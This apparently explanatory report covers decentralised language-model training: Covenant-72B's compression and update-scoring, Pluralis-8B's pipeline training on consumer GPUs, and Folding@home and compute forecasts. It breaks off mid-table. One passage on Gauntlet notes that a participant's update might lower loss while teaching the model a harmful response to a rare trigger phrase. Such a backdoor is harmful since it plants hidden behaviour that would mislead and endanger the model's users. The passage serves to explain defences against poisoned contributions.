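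*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports a model of 72.7 billion parameters, trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens. At the usual six operations per parameter per token, that is 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, eight times as much as INTELLECT-1. A pseudo-gradient for a model this size is 291 GB at 32 bits per number, and any participant might send a useless or harmful one. The team used two methods, SparseLoCo to shrink the pseudo-gradients and Gauntlet to judge them.

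### Sending 64 changes out of every 4,096

Sarfi, Thérien and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining*, built SparseLoCo on DiLoCo. After its inner steps (30 per round in the Covenant run), each node divides its pseudo-gradient into blocks of 4,096 changes and sends only the 64 largest in each block, whether positive or negative. Each takes 2 bits for its rounded value and 12 bits for its position in the block, since 12 bits can distinguish 4,096 positions. The saving is

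(4,096 × 32) ÷ (64 × 14) ≈ 146

An update for the whole model shrinks to about 16 Gbit, or 2 GB, most of which is used to store positions. Sarfi and colleagues describe a shorter code for positions that adds almost no delay, but Lidin and colleagues found such codes too slow in practice and kept the plain 12 bits per position.

Each node saves what it leaves out and adds it to its next update. This is error feedback. For node *m*, with pseudo-gradient *Δₘ* and saved remainder *eₘ*, a merge among *M* nodes works as follows:

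1. Add the old remainder, slightly reduced, to the new changes: *aₘ* = *βeₘ* + *Δₘ*
2. Select and round the largest values to get the message: *sₘ* = *Q*(Top-64(*aₘ*))
3. Save the rest: *eₘ* ← *aₘ* − *sₘ*
4. Average everyone's messages and update the shared weights: *θ* ← *θ* − *η* × (1/*M*) Σ *sₘ*

The Covenant team set *β* to 0.95 and *η*, the size of the outer step, to 1 for most of the run. If a weight keeps moving by 0.01 per round without making the top 64, its saved total grows to 0.0195 in the second round and 0.0285 in the third, and eventually becomes large enough to send.

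The remainder also includes rounding errors, which probably explains why 2 bits are enough here. In Google's DiLoCo test, 2-bit messages raised the loss by 32%. In an ablation by Sarfi and colleagues, the loss was 2.72 with 32 bits, 2.73 with 2 bits, and 4.98 with 1 bit.

Error feedback replaces DiLoCo's outer momentum, because both accumulate updates over several rounds. Adding Nesterov momentum to SparseLoCo, which already uses error feedback, raised the loss from 2.72 to 3.39.

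The next table shows the method's final loss with more nodes and less frequent merges, for a 512-million-parameter model trained on 10 billion tokens. Ordinary data parallelism reached a loss of 2.69.

| Method | Merge every 15 steps, 8 nodes | Every 15 steps, 32 nodes | Every 100 steps, 8 nodes | Every 100 steps, 32 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiLoCo | 2.76 | 2.82 | 2.87 | 3.05 |
| SparseLoCo, 64 of 4,096 | 2.74 | 2.79 | 3.02 | 3.21 |
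| SparseLoCo, 512 of 4,096 | 2.76 | 2.82 | 2.85 | 3.02 |

With frequent merges, SparseLoCo beat DiLoCo while sending a small fraction of the data. With merges every 100 steps, a node had to send eight times as many values, up from 64 per block, to keep beating DiLoCo. The savings from merging rarely and from sending little therefore don't simply multiply, which is a problem for slow connections because they need both.

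### Scoring updates from strangers

Gauntlet comes from Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, who first used it to train a 1.2B model. A validator, a participant that deposits cryptocurrency as security for its honesty, tries out individual updates and measures what each does to the loss:

score = *L*(*θ*, *D*) − *L*(*θ* − *γΔ*, *D*)

*L* is the loss on a small sample of text *D*, and *γ* is a small step size. An update that lowers the loss from 2.50 to 2.49 scores 0.01, and one that raises it gets a negative score. The validator tests only some participants in each round, and scores vary a lot between rounds. It therefore ranks the tested participants against each other and feeds the rankings into a rating system of the kind used for multiplayer games.

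Since all participants can read each other's updates, one could copy another's update and collect the reward. Gauntlet therefore assigns each participant particular text to train on. An update trained on that text should improve the model more on it than on random text, and the validator checks for this difference. A copied update doesn't show it because it was trained on the text assigned to someone else.

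Tests that need less computation cover many more participants. The validator checks that an update arrived on time and in the right format, and that the sender's copy of the model matches its own. In the original design, each failure cut one part of the participant's score by a quarter, so five failures in a row left less than a quarter of that part.

The 72B run rescaled all updates relative to their median size so that none could dominate the average. Ratings alone would not prevent this, because they fall over several rounds and a single enormous update could ruin the average before then. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the system remains vulnerable to malicious behaviour that the scores miss. Testing loss on ordinary text might not catch an update that lowers the loss slightly but also teaches the model a harmful response to some rare phrase.

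On average, 24.4 participants submitted updates in each round of the 72B run, and 16.9 had theirs merged. Lidin and colleagues list failed checks, suspected copying and poor quality as reasons for rejection, but don't say how common each was. We also can't tell how many rejected participants were cheating and how many had made a mistake.

### Cloud storage and a lead validator

The nodes exchanged updates through cloud storage and never connected to each other. Each node uploaded its update to its own storage space at Cloudflare, a large cloud company, and posted the location and a read key on the blockchain. The validator chose up to 20 updates, and all the nodes downloaded those and applied the same merge. Using cloud storage avoids firewall problems and gives every update a reliable timestamp, but it also makes the run dependent on one provider.

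Anyone could join the run, but it had a few machines whose failure affected everyone. The validator with the largest deposit published the list of accepted updates and kept the saved copies of the model that newcomers loaded. Covenant AI's *Checkpoint-One*, a progress report from early in the run, says that validators sometimes ran out of memory or otherwise became unstable, which could leave participants out of sync with the shared model.

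Downloading every update separately also limits how far the pool can grow. In a pool of 20 nodes, each receives 19 messages of 16 Gbit, but in a pool of 1,000 each would receive 999, or nearly 16,000 Gbit per merge. Beyond about 74 nodes, each would download less if they passed full 8-bit updates around a ring, as INTELLECT-1 did. A central server could add up the updates first, but the participants would have to trust or check its arithmetic.

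### What a node was

Covenant AI told participants that they needed at least eight B200s, or equivalent hardware, to be competitive. The B200 is a newer and faster data-centre GPU than the H100. Training usually ran on 20 nodes or fewer, with roughly 135 such chips in use at a time, and at most 160 if no node had more than eight.

Most machines had too little memory to take part. Ordinary training of this model takes about 1,160 GB, nearly twice the GPU memory of an INTELLECT-1 server. SparseLoCo also needs space for the saved remainders, which the nodes kept in main memory during training and swapped with the optimizer's data when it was time to merge.

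Each node also had to finish its share of a round within 20 minutes, using eight B200s. That share was 30 batches of 192 passages, with 2,048 tokens in each passage, which takes about 5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP to process. A desktop processor that performs a trillion operations per second would need about two months.

The payment rule also favored powerful nodes. In the original Gauntlet design, a participant's reward grew with the square of its score, measured from the lowest score in the pool. If scores were proportional to computing power, someone who split one strong node into ten weak ones would earn a tenth as much in total. Lidin and colleagues chose this rule deliberately, to attract fewer, more powerful nodes.

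The run began on 12 September 2025, and at least 70 registered identities contributed to the model. Lidin and colleagues treat 70 as a minimum number of participants, because an identity can change owners. But one owner can also register several identities, so the number of separate people or companies could be lower.

Fewer nodes took part than planned, so the team lengthened the run to reach the intended amount of text, by holding the inner learning rate steady for 13,500 steps. The total of 1.1 trillion tokens is an estimate, because participants sent only updates and could change how much text they processed. TAO Daily's *Covenant AI’s TGIF Recap* later reported that participants had little room left to optimise once they had paid for B200s, and that performance no longer improved the way it had in smaller runs.

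### Seventy seconds of communication

Each round had 20 minutes of computing and an average of 70 seconds of communication, so the chips were busy 94.5% of the time. INTELLECT-1 had needed several minutes per merge for a model a seventh of the size. Lidin and colleagues say that no node downloaded faster than 500 Mbit/s or uploaded faster than 110 Mbit/s.

Those speeds are too low to exchange messages of this size in 70 seconds. At 110 Mbit/s, uploading one 16 Gbit update takes 145 seconds, twice the whole communication time. Downloading 19 others at 500 Mbit/s takes ten minutes. Doing that in 70 seconds would require 4.3 Gbit/s, more than eight times the stated limit, and even the average of 16.9 contributors would require about seven times the limit. An optimal encoding of the positions would shrink the messages by only a third.

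Sarfi and colleagues give the same figures but say they come from a test on a 70B model with 20 participants, with speeds observed at one test node. An earlier version of their paper, which mentioned real runs only up to 8B, already included these figures. The 70 seconds may therefore come from a trial before the main run, though that figure is consistent with the 6% communication overhead that Covenant AI reported during the run.

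The factor of eight could arise because the limits apply to each of a node's eight GPUs, since each GPU compresses its own part of the model. It could also be a unit error, with megabits written instead of megabytes, which are eight times as large. Either way, the node would have had 4 Gbit/s for downloads and 0.88 Gbit/s for uploads, and the transfers would take roughly the reported time. It is unclear from either paper which explanation is right, so the timing is more believable than the claim that ordinary 500 Mbit/s connections were enough.

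A typical home connection could upload one update in under four and a half minutes at 60 Mbit/s. Downloading the other 19 updates at 100 Mbit/s would take 50 minutes.

### How good the model was

Lidin and colleagues compared Covenant-72B with two models trained in data centres: Llama 2 70B, from 2023, and K2, a 65B model from the research project LLM360 (unrelated to Kimi K2). The table gives scores in percent. In WinoGrande, one of the tests, a model works out what an ambiguous word refers to.

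| Model | Training tokens | MMLU | ARC-Challenge | HellaSwag | WinoGrande |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covenant-72B before the final phase | 1.09 trillion | 62.5 | 56.4 | 81.4 | 75.7 |
| Covenant-72B | 1.1 trillion | 67.1 | 56.8 | 80.6 | 75.9 |
| K2, 65B | 1.4 trillion | 65.5 | 53.8 | 82.9 | 76.4 |
| Llama 2 70B | 2 trillion | 65.6 | 57.4 | 84.3 | 80.4 |

Covenant-72B performs about as well as K2, which used some 14% more computation. INTELLECT-1 did far worse in the same comparison, scoring 32.7% on MMLU. Covenant-72B's result suggests that infrequent merges of heavily compressed updates from untrusted participants do little harm to quality at this scale. Its lead on MMLU is less impressive than it looks, because it appeared only in a short final phase of training on 14 billion tokens of selected text, including instructions, code and mathematics. Before that phase, the model trailed both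 rivals on MMLU.

The models' training texts also differed, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of training over the internet. After ordinary fine-tuning, the chat version of Covenant-72B followed instructions better than the chat versions of K2 and Llama 2 70B, but scored 63.9% on school-level mathematics problems, compared with 79.0% for K2.

Covenant-72B is weak by the standards of 2026. Clark (2026) writes in *ImportAI 449* that people would have been pleased with it in 2023 or 2024 but that it is a bit old-fashioned now.

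### The network since March 2026

On 9 April 2026, Covenant AI announced that it was leaving Bittensor. According to The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026), Covenant's founder, Sam Dare, accused Bittensor's co-founder Jacob Steeves of controlling a network that was supposed to be decentralised, suspending payments to Covenant's parts of it, and shutting down some of Covenant's infrastructure. The next day, The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* reported that Steeves, a co-author of the Gauntlet paper, denied having the power to suspend payments. Dare said Covenant would continue its work on decentralised training elsewhere.

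Steeves replaced Covenant's training system with a contest called Teutonic. TAO Daily's *Teutonic Is Live* reports that the contest started on 13 April with a 0.9B model and that Steeves aims to reach a trillion parameters. Participants no longer merge updates. Each takes the current best model, trains it separately using any method and hardware, and submits the result. If the new model predicts test text clearly better than the current best, it becomes the starting point for everyone else, and its owner collects the rewards.

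A 70-day round of this contest ended in August. Dendrite Holdings' *Teutonic-I 10B* says it ran 2,163 comparisons, in which the challenger won 203 times. The resulting model has 8.6 billion parameters, an eighth as many as Covenant-72B, but beat it on ten of 11 tests:

| Test | Teutonic-I, 8.6B | Covenant-72B |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 75.3 | 67.1 |
| ARC-Challenge | 63.8 | 56.8 |
| HellaSwag | 79.4 | 80.6 |
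| GPQA, advanced science | 34.0 | 30.0 |
| MATH-500, competition mathematics | 39.4 | 20.8 |

The same comparison includes Quasar-Preview, an 18B model that scored 71.4% on MATH-500. Dendrite Holdings doesn't identify the training texts or say whether anyone checked them for test questions, so some of Teutonic-I's lead may not reflect real ability. The contest also avoids the problem SparseLoCo was meant to solve, because participants pass along finished models instead of training one together. Each therefore needs enough hardware to train the whole model alone.

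## Pluralis-8B: training on consumer graphics cards

Pluralis-8B is a language model with 8.6 billion parameters that strangers helped train in 2026, mostly on graphics cards made for gaming PCs and workstations. Pluralis Research split it into seven stages, and each contributor's node held only one stage, about a tenth of the model. In INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B, every node had to hold the whole model and everything needed to train it. Pluralis-8B is therefore the closest test so far of training a large model on weak machines.

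In *Decentralized Training Looms*, the company's founder, Long (2024), wrote that the company aimed to create a publicly owned competitor to the few companies that make the largest models. Long argued that slow connections and small devices were not fundamental obstacles if nodes split a model by layers and compressed what they sent each other.

### Why wider layers need less bandwidth

In pipeline parallelism, computing grows faster than communication as layers get wider. *SWARM Parallelism* (Ryabinin, Dettmers and colleagues, 2023) calls this the square-cube law. In the paper's simplified model, each stage multiplies two *n* × *n* tables of numbers, which takes about *n*³ operations, and then passes on *n*² numbers. Doubling *n* therefore multiplies the computing by eight and the data sent by four.

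In a language model, the width *d* is how many numbers the model uses to represent each token. A layer has about 12*d*² weights and needs about two operations per weight for each token, but it passes on only *d* numbers. For a stage with *L* layers, this gives

operations per number sent ≈ 24 × *L* × *d*

Doubling the width, or the number of layers per stage, gives the chip twice as much work to do while each number travels.

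Ryabinin and colleagues measured the effect on V100s, which are older data-centre GPUs, over 500 Mbit/s links. The table shows the share of time the GPUs were busy.

| Round-trip latency | Width 768 | Width 4,096 | Width 12,288 (as in GPT-3) | Width 4,096, three layers per stage, 8-bit messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 18% | 32% | 82% | 90% |
| 50 ms | 5% | 20% | 70% | 80% |
| 100 ms | 3% | 15% | 60% | 72% |
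| 200 ms | 2% | 10% | 49% | 59% |

Wide layers also need more memory, which limits how much weak machines can gain from this. A layer as wide as GPT-3's has about 1.8 billion weights. Training it takes 16 bytes per weight, or 29 GB in total, which is more than a 24 GB gaming card can hold.

SWARM, the training system in the same paper, has several nodes at every stage. It sends each piece of work to any available node in the next stage and chooses fast nodes more often. Like Petals, it works around failed nodes and moves nodes to the stages that need them most. Ryabinin and colleagues simulated these moves using a 32-hour record of real machines joining and leaving. By the last hour, throughput had fallen to 45% of the best possible without the moves, compared with 89% when they happened every five minutes.

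They also trained a model for about four weeks on 400 T4s, low-power data-centre GPUs that the cloud provider could take back at any time. Its loss fell much as it did in ordinary training on 128 A100s. The model had only 1 billion weights but reused each set in 16 layers, so it needed as much computing as a 13B model. Even with 8-bit messages, keeping a T4 fully busy took about 318 Mbit/s of upload, five times what a typical home has.

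### Sending one number in place of a hundred

Compressing the messages between stages is harder than compressing the updates in data parallelism. SparseLoCo can leave out most of an update because each node saves the rest for later. But an error in one stage's output goes straight into the next stage's calculation and can grow from layer to layer. *Subspace Networks* (Ramasinghe, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2025) tested three common compression methods on an eight-layer model: sending only the largest values, rounding, and approximating the table of numbers with smaller tables. The model did not train properly with any of them when messages were compressed about 100-fold.

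Their own method changes the model so that its messages contain less information to begin with. Each layer adds its result to the row of numbers it received. Suppose every layer could add only multiples of the row (1, 2, 2). A stage whose layers had added (5, 10, 10) in total could then send only the number 5, and the next stage could rebuild (5, 10, 10) exactly.

Subspace networks apply this idea with about 40 such basic rows in place of one. All nodes have a copy of these rows in a shared table, *U*. They can also look up a fixed starting row, *F*, for each token. If *X* is the row that a stage has calculated, it sends

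*S* = (*X* − *F*) × *U*

and the next stage recovers *X* by multiplying *S* by the transpose of *U* and adding *F*. Gradients travel back through the stages in the same compressed form.

Ramasinghe and colleagues trained a 2B model with one layer on each GPU, over simulated 80 Mbit/s links. Training ran at 36 tokens per second without compression and 592 with it, close to the 603 it reached over data-centre links. They then trained an 8B model on 64 small data-centre GPUs in four regions, with connections of 60 to 350 Mbit/s. With compression, this was as fast as training in one region and 13 times as fast as training across all four without it.

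Ramasinghe and colleagues call the compression lossless, which is true of the messages, but restricting what each layer can add still produces a different model. In a test with 640 million parameters and 12 billion training tokens, the restricted model did slightly better than an ordinary one, with a perplexity of 12.53 against 12.61. This is reassuring, though the test used a small model.

For Pluralis-8B, Avraham and colleagues built the restriction into the weight tables, which also shrank them. The model's 8.6 billion weights correspond to about 12 billion in an ordinary model. For a 4,096-token passage, compression reduced the data sent across each boundary between stages from 671 megabits to about 7. A home connection with a 60 Mbit/s upload could send the compressed data in 0.11 seconds, compared with 11 seconds for the uncompressed data.

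### Averaging 5% of the weights at a time

Nodes with the same stage also have to keep their weights similar. In Pluralis's earlier run, Node0, they exchanged gradients using a method called PowerSGD, which shortened the messages by replacing each large table of gradients with two narrow ones. The nodes still had to finish the exchange before every training step, because gradients change sharply from step to step and old ones are of little use. Spheron's guide to joining that run, *Pluralis Node0-7.5B*, lists a GPU with at least 16 GB of memory as a requirement.

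Weights change slowly, so nodes can average slightly old copies of them while training continues. Pluralis-8B used a method called AsyncSPARTA to do this for a small share of the weights at a time. Avraham and colleagues illustrate the saving with a single layer, or block, of the model:

12 × 5,120² weights × 32 bits ≈ 10 Gbit

At 200 Mbit/s, sending the whole block would take nearly a minute, while sending 5% of it (0.5 Gbit) takes about 2.5 seconds. The nodes averaged a different 5% every 20 steps, so they averaged each weight once every 400 steps. Compared with averaging all the weights at every step, this reduced the traffic 400-fold, the same factor as in INTELLECT-1.

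The averages arrive late, because the nodes keep training while the data travels. *AsyncMesh* (2026), which introduced AsyncSPARTA, describes this as staleness. If a node simply replaced its weights with the average, it would lose whatever it had learned in the meantime. It therefore adds only the difference between the average and the copy it sent:

new weight = current weight + (average − copy sent)

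Suppose a node sends a weight of 1.00 and the average comes back as 0.96. If training has meanwhile moved the node's own weight to 1.03, the new value is 0.99, which is the average plus the node's own change of 0.03.

### The path of a training passage

Agora, the software behind the run, uses programs called trainers to carry data between stages. A trainer needs no GPU and holds no part of the model. One training step works as follows:

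1. A trainer sends a passage to a node in the first stage and receives the result.
2. It forwards this result to a node in the next stage and continues until the last stage has calculated the loss.
3. It goes back through the same nodes in reverse order. Each node repeats its forward calculation, works out the gradient for its own weights and returns the gradient that the previous stage needs.
4. Once the nodes in a stage have processed 2,048 passages between them, each updates its weights using only its own gradients.

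Each trainer handled one passage at a time, so it took 745 trainers to keep the whole pipeline busy. As in SWARM, the trainers gave more work to faster nodes and skipped nodes that failed.

In SWARM, any node in a stage could handle the return trip. This doesn't work well with AsyncSPARTA, because the weights of nodes in a stage differ slightly between averaging steps. In Avraham and colleagues' test on a 1B model, using a different node for the return trip raised the loss by about 0.4 after 8,000 steps.

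A new node first downloaded a saved copy of its stage, which could be up to 500 steps old. For the next 400 steps it only received averages, to bring its weights up to date. For another 100 steps it processed passages, but its weights were not yet included in the averages. At about 50 seconds per step, a node needed nearly seven hours before it could influence the model. A home computer that was on for eight hours a day and restarted from a saved copy each time would spend most of its time catching up.

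### Forty days of joining and leaving

The run lasted from 14 May to 23 June 2026 and covered 500 billion tokens. It used 3.08 × 10²² FLOP, about half as much as INTELLECT-1 and a sixteenth as much as Covenant-72B. Only Pluralis's own nodes took part in the first 5,000 steps. After that, 330 contributor nodes from 176 operators joined at various times, with about 60 online at once.

Avraham and colleagues counted 669 joins and 607 departures, including repeat visits by the same nodes. A node left roughly every 80 minutes, and the average stay was about three days. INTELLECT-1 had to pause whenever a node joined, but Pluralis-8B kept training. Throughput held at about 170,000 tokens per second, apart from two temporary drops, one after a large loss of nodes in a middle stage and the other after a shortage of trainers.

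The pool processed 4.2 training tokens for every trillion operations it could theoretically perform, which is 63% of the efficiency of a cluster of H100s training Llama 3.1 8B. It was rated at almost 40,000 trillion operations per second, so by this comparison its roughly 100 machines did the work of about 25 H100s. The comparison is approximate because the two models have different designs.

The contributors' GPUs, which ran the middle stages, were busy only 42–50% of the time. The team kept more nodes in those stages than it needed so that departures wouldn't slow the run. Above the minimum of 200 Mbit/s, extra bandwidth didn't help a node process more passages. Nodes with the longest delays processed about 40% fewer passages than those with the shortest, partly because they had slower cards.

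Training loss ended at 2.41. The team also trained the same model on a dedicated cluster, with the same compression and sparse averaging but reliable connections. That run's loss was slightly lower, but it stopped after 27,000 steps, while Pluralis-8B continued to 60,000. This is good evidence that scattered, unreliable nodes did little harm in the first 45% of training. It can't show how much harm the compression did, because both runs used it.

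The final loss may also understate what the method can do. The team had scheduled the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, over 154,900 steps. When the run stopped, the rate was still above 60% of its peak. Models usually improve as the rate falls towards zero at the end of training.

Near step 40,000, many contributors left at once. Avraham and colleagues don't know why, but suggest that an operator may have withdrawn or a hosting company may have had an outage. The departures briefly disturbed the training loss, which recovered without intervention within a few thousand steps, or a few days at most. Pluralis's own nodes stayed online throughout, so at least four copies of every stage survived.

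### Uneven machines and failed averages

Avraham and colleagues tested how much unevenness and failure the method could tolerate on a 1B model. In one test, they slowed some connections until the fastest nodes processed about ten times as many passages as the slowest. Training progressed about as well as with equal nodes. However, all the nodes had the same type of GPU, so the test doesn't cover differences in memory or chips.

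The team then added 36 nodes with 80-millisecond delays. Averaging sometimes took more than four and a half minutes, and seven of the new nodes failed so often that they shut themselves down. The loss fell more slowly for a while, then returned to its earlier course.

In another test, the team deliberately made nodes fail during averaging. Training slowed markedly when fewer than about 85% of the expected nodes completed a round, and it recovered once the faulty nodes were gone. This threshold comes from a single run of a small model, so it is only a rough guide. Because of this result, nodes training Pluralis-8B had to leave if they failed in two of any three consecutive rounds.

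In the public run, nodes often missed an average completely. Copies of the middle stages drifted further apart during bad periods, around steps 10,000, 40,000 and 50,000, but the next successful averages brought them back together. Between averages, the copies typically differed slightly more than their average moved in 500 steps. Avraham and colleagues take this as a sign that averaging every 10 steps might work better than every 20.

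### How weak the nodes were

Contributors had to meet four minimum requirements:

| | Minimum requirement | Median among contributors |
|---|---|---|
| GPU memory | 24 GB | – |
| Main memory | 80 GB | 504 GB |
| Download speed | 200 Mbit/s | 703 Mbit/s |
| Network latency | At most 80 ms | 28 ms |

Few home computers have 80 GB of main memory, and a median of 504 GB suggests that many contributors had put consumer cards in servers or rented such machines. Over the whole run, 55% of the nodes had RTX 4090 or 5090 gaming cards, 22% had the L40S, a data-centre card, and the rest had workstation cards. By late June, the L40S had become the most common card, in 35% of the nodes online.

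Training required far more memory than the model's data structures took up. A contributor's stage had about 0.9 billion weights, which come to 14.5 GB at 16 bytes each. Agora kept the optimizer's data in main memory to leave room on the GPU for activations. Nodes also needed memory for incoming work and the averaging.

Bandwidth seems less of an obstacle than in the earlier projects. With about 16 nodes per stage, each node processed around 2.6 passages per second. Sending the compressed results forward and the gradients back used about 35 Mbit/s of upload. About every 17 minutes, each node also sent 1.45 Gbit of weights for averaging. A node with 60 Mbit/s of upload could send these weights in about a minute using the remaining 25 Mbit/s, well within the limit of two and a half minutes.

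This leaves little margin for an unsteady connection. In simulations, more averaging rounds were incomplete at 50 and 100 Mbit/s than at 200 Mbit/s, although nodes still received nearly all the data. So a fast home connection could probably support a node like those in Pluralis-8B. An ordinary home computer would fall short mainly because of its memory and GPU.

### What Pluralis ran itself

Contributors could join only the five middle stages. Pluralis ran 44 nodes of its own:

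| Part of the model | Layers | Pluralis nodes | Contributor nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage | 6 | 8 | 0 |
| Each of five middle stages | 4 | 4 | About 12 |
| Last stage | 6 | 16 | 0 |
| Whole model | 32 | 44 | About 60 |

The last stage needed the most computing because it also had to calculate a probability for each of the 128,256 tokens in the vocabulary. Pluralis's nodes in the first and last stages were each rated at about 504 trillion operations per second. If its nodes in the middle stages were equally powerful, Pluralis supplied about 56% of the pool's computing power and the contributors 44%.

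Only Pluralis nodes did the averaging. Contributors sent their weights to these nodes and received the results, so a contributor who left in the middle of a round could not disrupt it for the others. Avraham and colleagues say that no single party ever holds the full model. This was true of each separate role in the design, but Pluralis had nodes in all seven stages and so had every part of the model.

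A central service called the Authorizer decided which nodes could join. It checked each node's hardware and connection, confirmed that its software was unmodified and assigned it to the stage that most needed help. It then issued a signed credential, which other nodes could check without contacting the service. Credentials expired after a short time, so Pluralis could exclude a node by refusing to renew them. Someone could also stop the run through the Authorizer. The Authorizer's checks don't prove that a node calculates its gradients correctly.

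The run was permissionless in the sense that anyone who met the requirements could apply, but most applicants never got in. Clients at 612 internet addresses made 3.3 million requests, mostly repeated attempts while the run was full. Clients at 208 of those addresses got in at least once, after a median wait of 5.8 hours.

### More nodes or a larger model

Pluralis could not have admitted everyone without causing problems. Each additional node in a stage is another copy of that stage that can drift from the others. For this reason, the team left the last stage at 16 nodes, even though that stage was slowing the whole pipeline. Contributors also slowed the shared directory that nodes used to find each other. Looking up or storing an entry took nine to ten times as long after they joined.

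Splitting the model into more stages would make room for more nodes without adding copies. But each passage has to return to its trainer after every stage, so more stages would add delay and require more trainers. Avraham and colleagues expect the method to suit larger models better because, by the square-cube argument, wider layers leave more time to hide communication. They acknowledge that larger stages would also take longer to download and average.

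Long argued in 2024 that a similar approach could train even trillion-parameter models, if they had enough layers. Long puts one layer of Llama 3 70B at about 2 GB, with 16 bits per weight. Ordinary training needs eight times that, or 16 GB, so a 24 GB card could hold one layer. A single copy of the 80-layer model would therefore need at least 80 nodes, though keeping the optimizer's data in main memory would reduce that number. No public run has tested this method with so many stages.

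CrowdGPT's *Crowd-v1* avoids the problem by using a model small enough for each participant to hold in full. Its 658 million parameters take up about 1.3 GB at 16 bits. Ordinary training needs about 10.5 GB, not counting activations, and many gaming PCs can provide that. CrowdGPT released the model in 2026 with random weights, for participants to download and train together. It can't yet write coherent text, and it is less than a tenth the size of Pluralis-8B.

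## Folding@home, botnets and exposed AI servers: what large pools contain

Pluralis-8B ran on about 100 machines at a time. Much larger pools exist, but people built them for other work, such as simulating proteins, mining cryptocurrency or disguising where internet traffic comes from. How useful a pool is for a language model depends on the kind of machines in it as well as the number.

The largest volunteer pool was Folding@home, which simulates how proteins move. Anyone can join by installing a program on a home computer. In April 2020, early in the COVID-19 pandemic, the project reported a speed of 2.43 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. TechSpot's *Folding@home project passes 2.4 ExaFLOPS, more than the top 500 supercomputers combined* (2020) describes this as more than ten times the peak speed of Summit, then the fastest supercomputer.

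### How large Folding@home really was

Folding@home's pool grew because people wanted to help against the coronavirus. *SARS-CoV-2 Simulations Go Exascale to Capture Spike Opening and Reveal Cryptic Pockets* (Zimmerman, Porter and colleagues, 2021) reports that it went from about 30,000 active devices to over a million in less than three months. *Folding@home’s fight against COVID-19 enlists big tech, gamers, pro soccer* (Strait, 2020) describes organisations and individuals "from all walks of life" joining.

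Nobody could measure the pool's speed directly, because volunteers' machines contacted the project's servers only at the beginning and end of each task. The project's public figure counted every device that had returned work in the last 50 days, as Shilov (2020), in *Folding@Home Reaches Exascale*, explains, so it included machines that had since stopped. Zimmerman and colleagues counted over three days instead and found about 280,000 GPUs and 4.8 million processor cores. They then assumed a modest speed for each:

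280,000 × 3.53 trillion + 4.8 million × 0.0127 trillion ≈ 1.05 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s

They report 1.01 × 10¹⁸, presumably because the device counts above are rounded. The GPUs supplied about 94% of it.

The 3.53 trillion figure is the number of operations an ordinary processor would need to match the GPU's work. The GPU performs only 1.67 trillion, which would put the whole pool at about 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. However, the assumed speeds were deliberately low. A gaming card from 2014 performs 5 trillion operations per second, and each core of a desktop processor from 2013 performs 46 billion. If every device had been that fast, the pool would have reached 1.6 × 10¹⁸. The published peak of 2.43 × 10¹⁸ therefore probably overstates what the pool could do at one moment.

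By March 2023 the pool had shrunk to about 44,000 processors and 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, roughly 1% of its published peak speed.

### Why protein simulation suits volunteers

When Folding@home began in 2000, simulating the folding of even a small protein could take thousands of years on one computer. Its researchers found ways to replace one long simulation with many short ones that don't depend on each other:

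1. The researchers choose a varied set of shapes that the protein might take.
2. A server sends one of these shapes to a volunteer's computer, as a "work unit".
3. The computer simulates the protein's movements from there, which takes between tens of minutes and a few days.
4. The computer returns the result, and the researchers combine many results into a statistical map of the protein's shapes and how often it moves between them.

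If a volunteer switches off a computer, the project loses one work unit and can send that unit to someone else. A slow computer delays only its own result. In a pipeline, a slow computer would also delay the nodes after it.

Some of the research did require one step to wait for another. To find good starting shapes for the coronavirus's spike protein, Zimmerman and colleagues ran 22 rounds of simulations on Microsoft's cloud, using the results of each round to choose where the next would begin. The volunteers then ran the independent simulations, which covered 57 times as much simulated time. Prime Intellect divided the work on INTELLECT-2 in a similar way.

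Work units also need very little bandwidth. At the peak, volunteers sent back about 6 terabytes of results per hour, or 13 Gbit/s. Spread over a million devices, that averages 13 kbit/s each. A node in Pluralis-8B sent about 35 Mbit/s, some 2,600 times as much, even with compressed messages. Together, the small uploads still took up a lot of server space. TechSpot reports that the project's director, Greg Bowman, said staff had to delay some new projects while they moved data off the servers to make room.

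Folding@home is therefore strong evidence that volunteers can supply a lot of arithmetic, but it does little to show that they could supply it to a single large model.

### How far decentralised training could grow

Epoch AI used Folding@home in its December 2025 forecast of how large decentralised training runs could become. It estimated that the computation in such runs had grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20-fold a year, while the largest runs in data centres grew about fivefold a year. The largest decentralised runs were about 1,000 times smaller than the largest data-centre runs. If both trends continued, the decentralised runs would catch up around the middle of 2031.

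Epoch AI doubted that the faster trend could last that long and looked for a ceiling. A pool with Folding@home's published peak speed, running for 100 days, would perform

2.43 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s × 8.64 million seconds ≈ 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP

which is close to the training of GPT-4. This assumes that the pool trains at full speed the whole time, which no training run does.

Bitcoin mining gives a much higher ceiling, because it shows how much scattered owners have invested when they expected a profit. Epoch AI valued the network's mining machines and buildings at about $30 billion, by multiplying one mining company's cost per unit of speed by the speed of the whole network. The same money would buy an AI data centre of about one gigawatt, enough for a training run of 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The comparison covers only money, since Bitcoin's specialised mining chips can't train a model.

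Epoch AI concluded from these two cases that the largest training networks could grow 30- to 3,000-fold. With longer runs, total computation could grow 50- to 5,000-fold.

Two numbers in the forecast are inconsistent. Epoch AI puts the speed of Covenant AI's network, the largest active one it found, at 9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, but Folding@home's peak was less than three times that, not 30 times. The details of the Covenant-72B run imply a much lower speed. Each node processed about 5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP in a round of roughly 21 minutes, so 20 nodes reached about 8 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. At Epoch AI's figure, the whole run would have taken six days, but it lasted months. Folding@home's peak was 30 times the lower speed, so the error seems to be in the stated speed and not in the range of 30 to 3,000.

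Epoch AI also expects the current growth to last three to six years. But at 20-fold a year, even a 5,000-fold increase would take less than three years, so growth could last six years only if it slowed.

### The forecast after a year

The table compares training runs with what the two larger pools might support. The figures for Folding@home and Bitcoin are hypothetical.

| Run or pool | Total computation, FLOP |
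|---|---|
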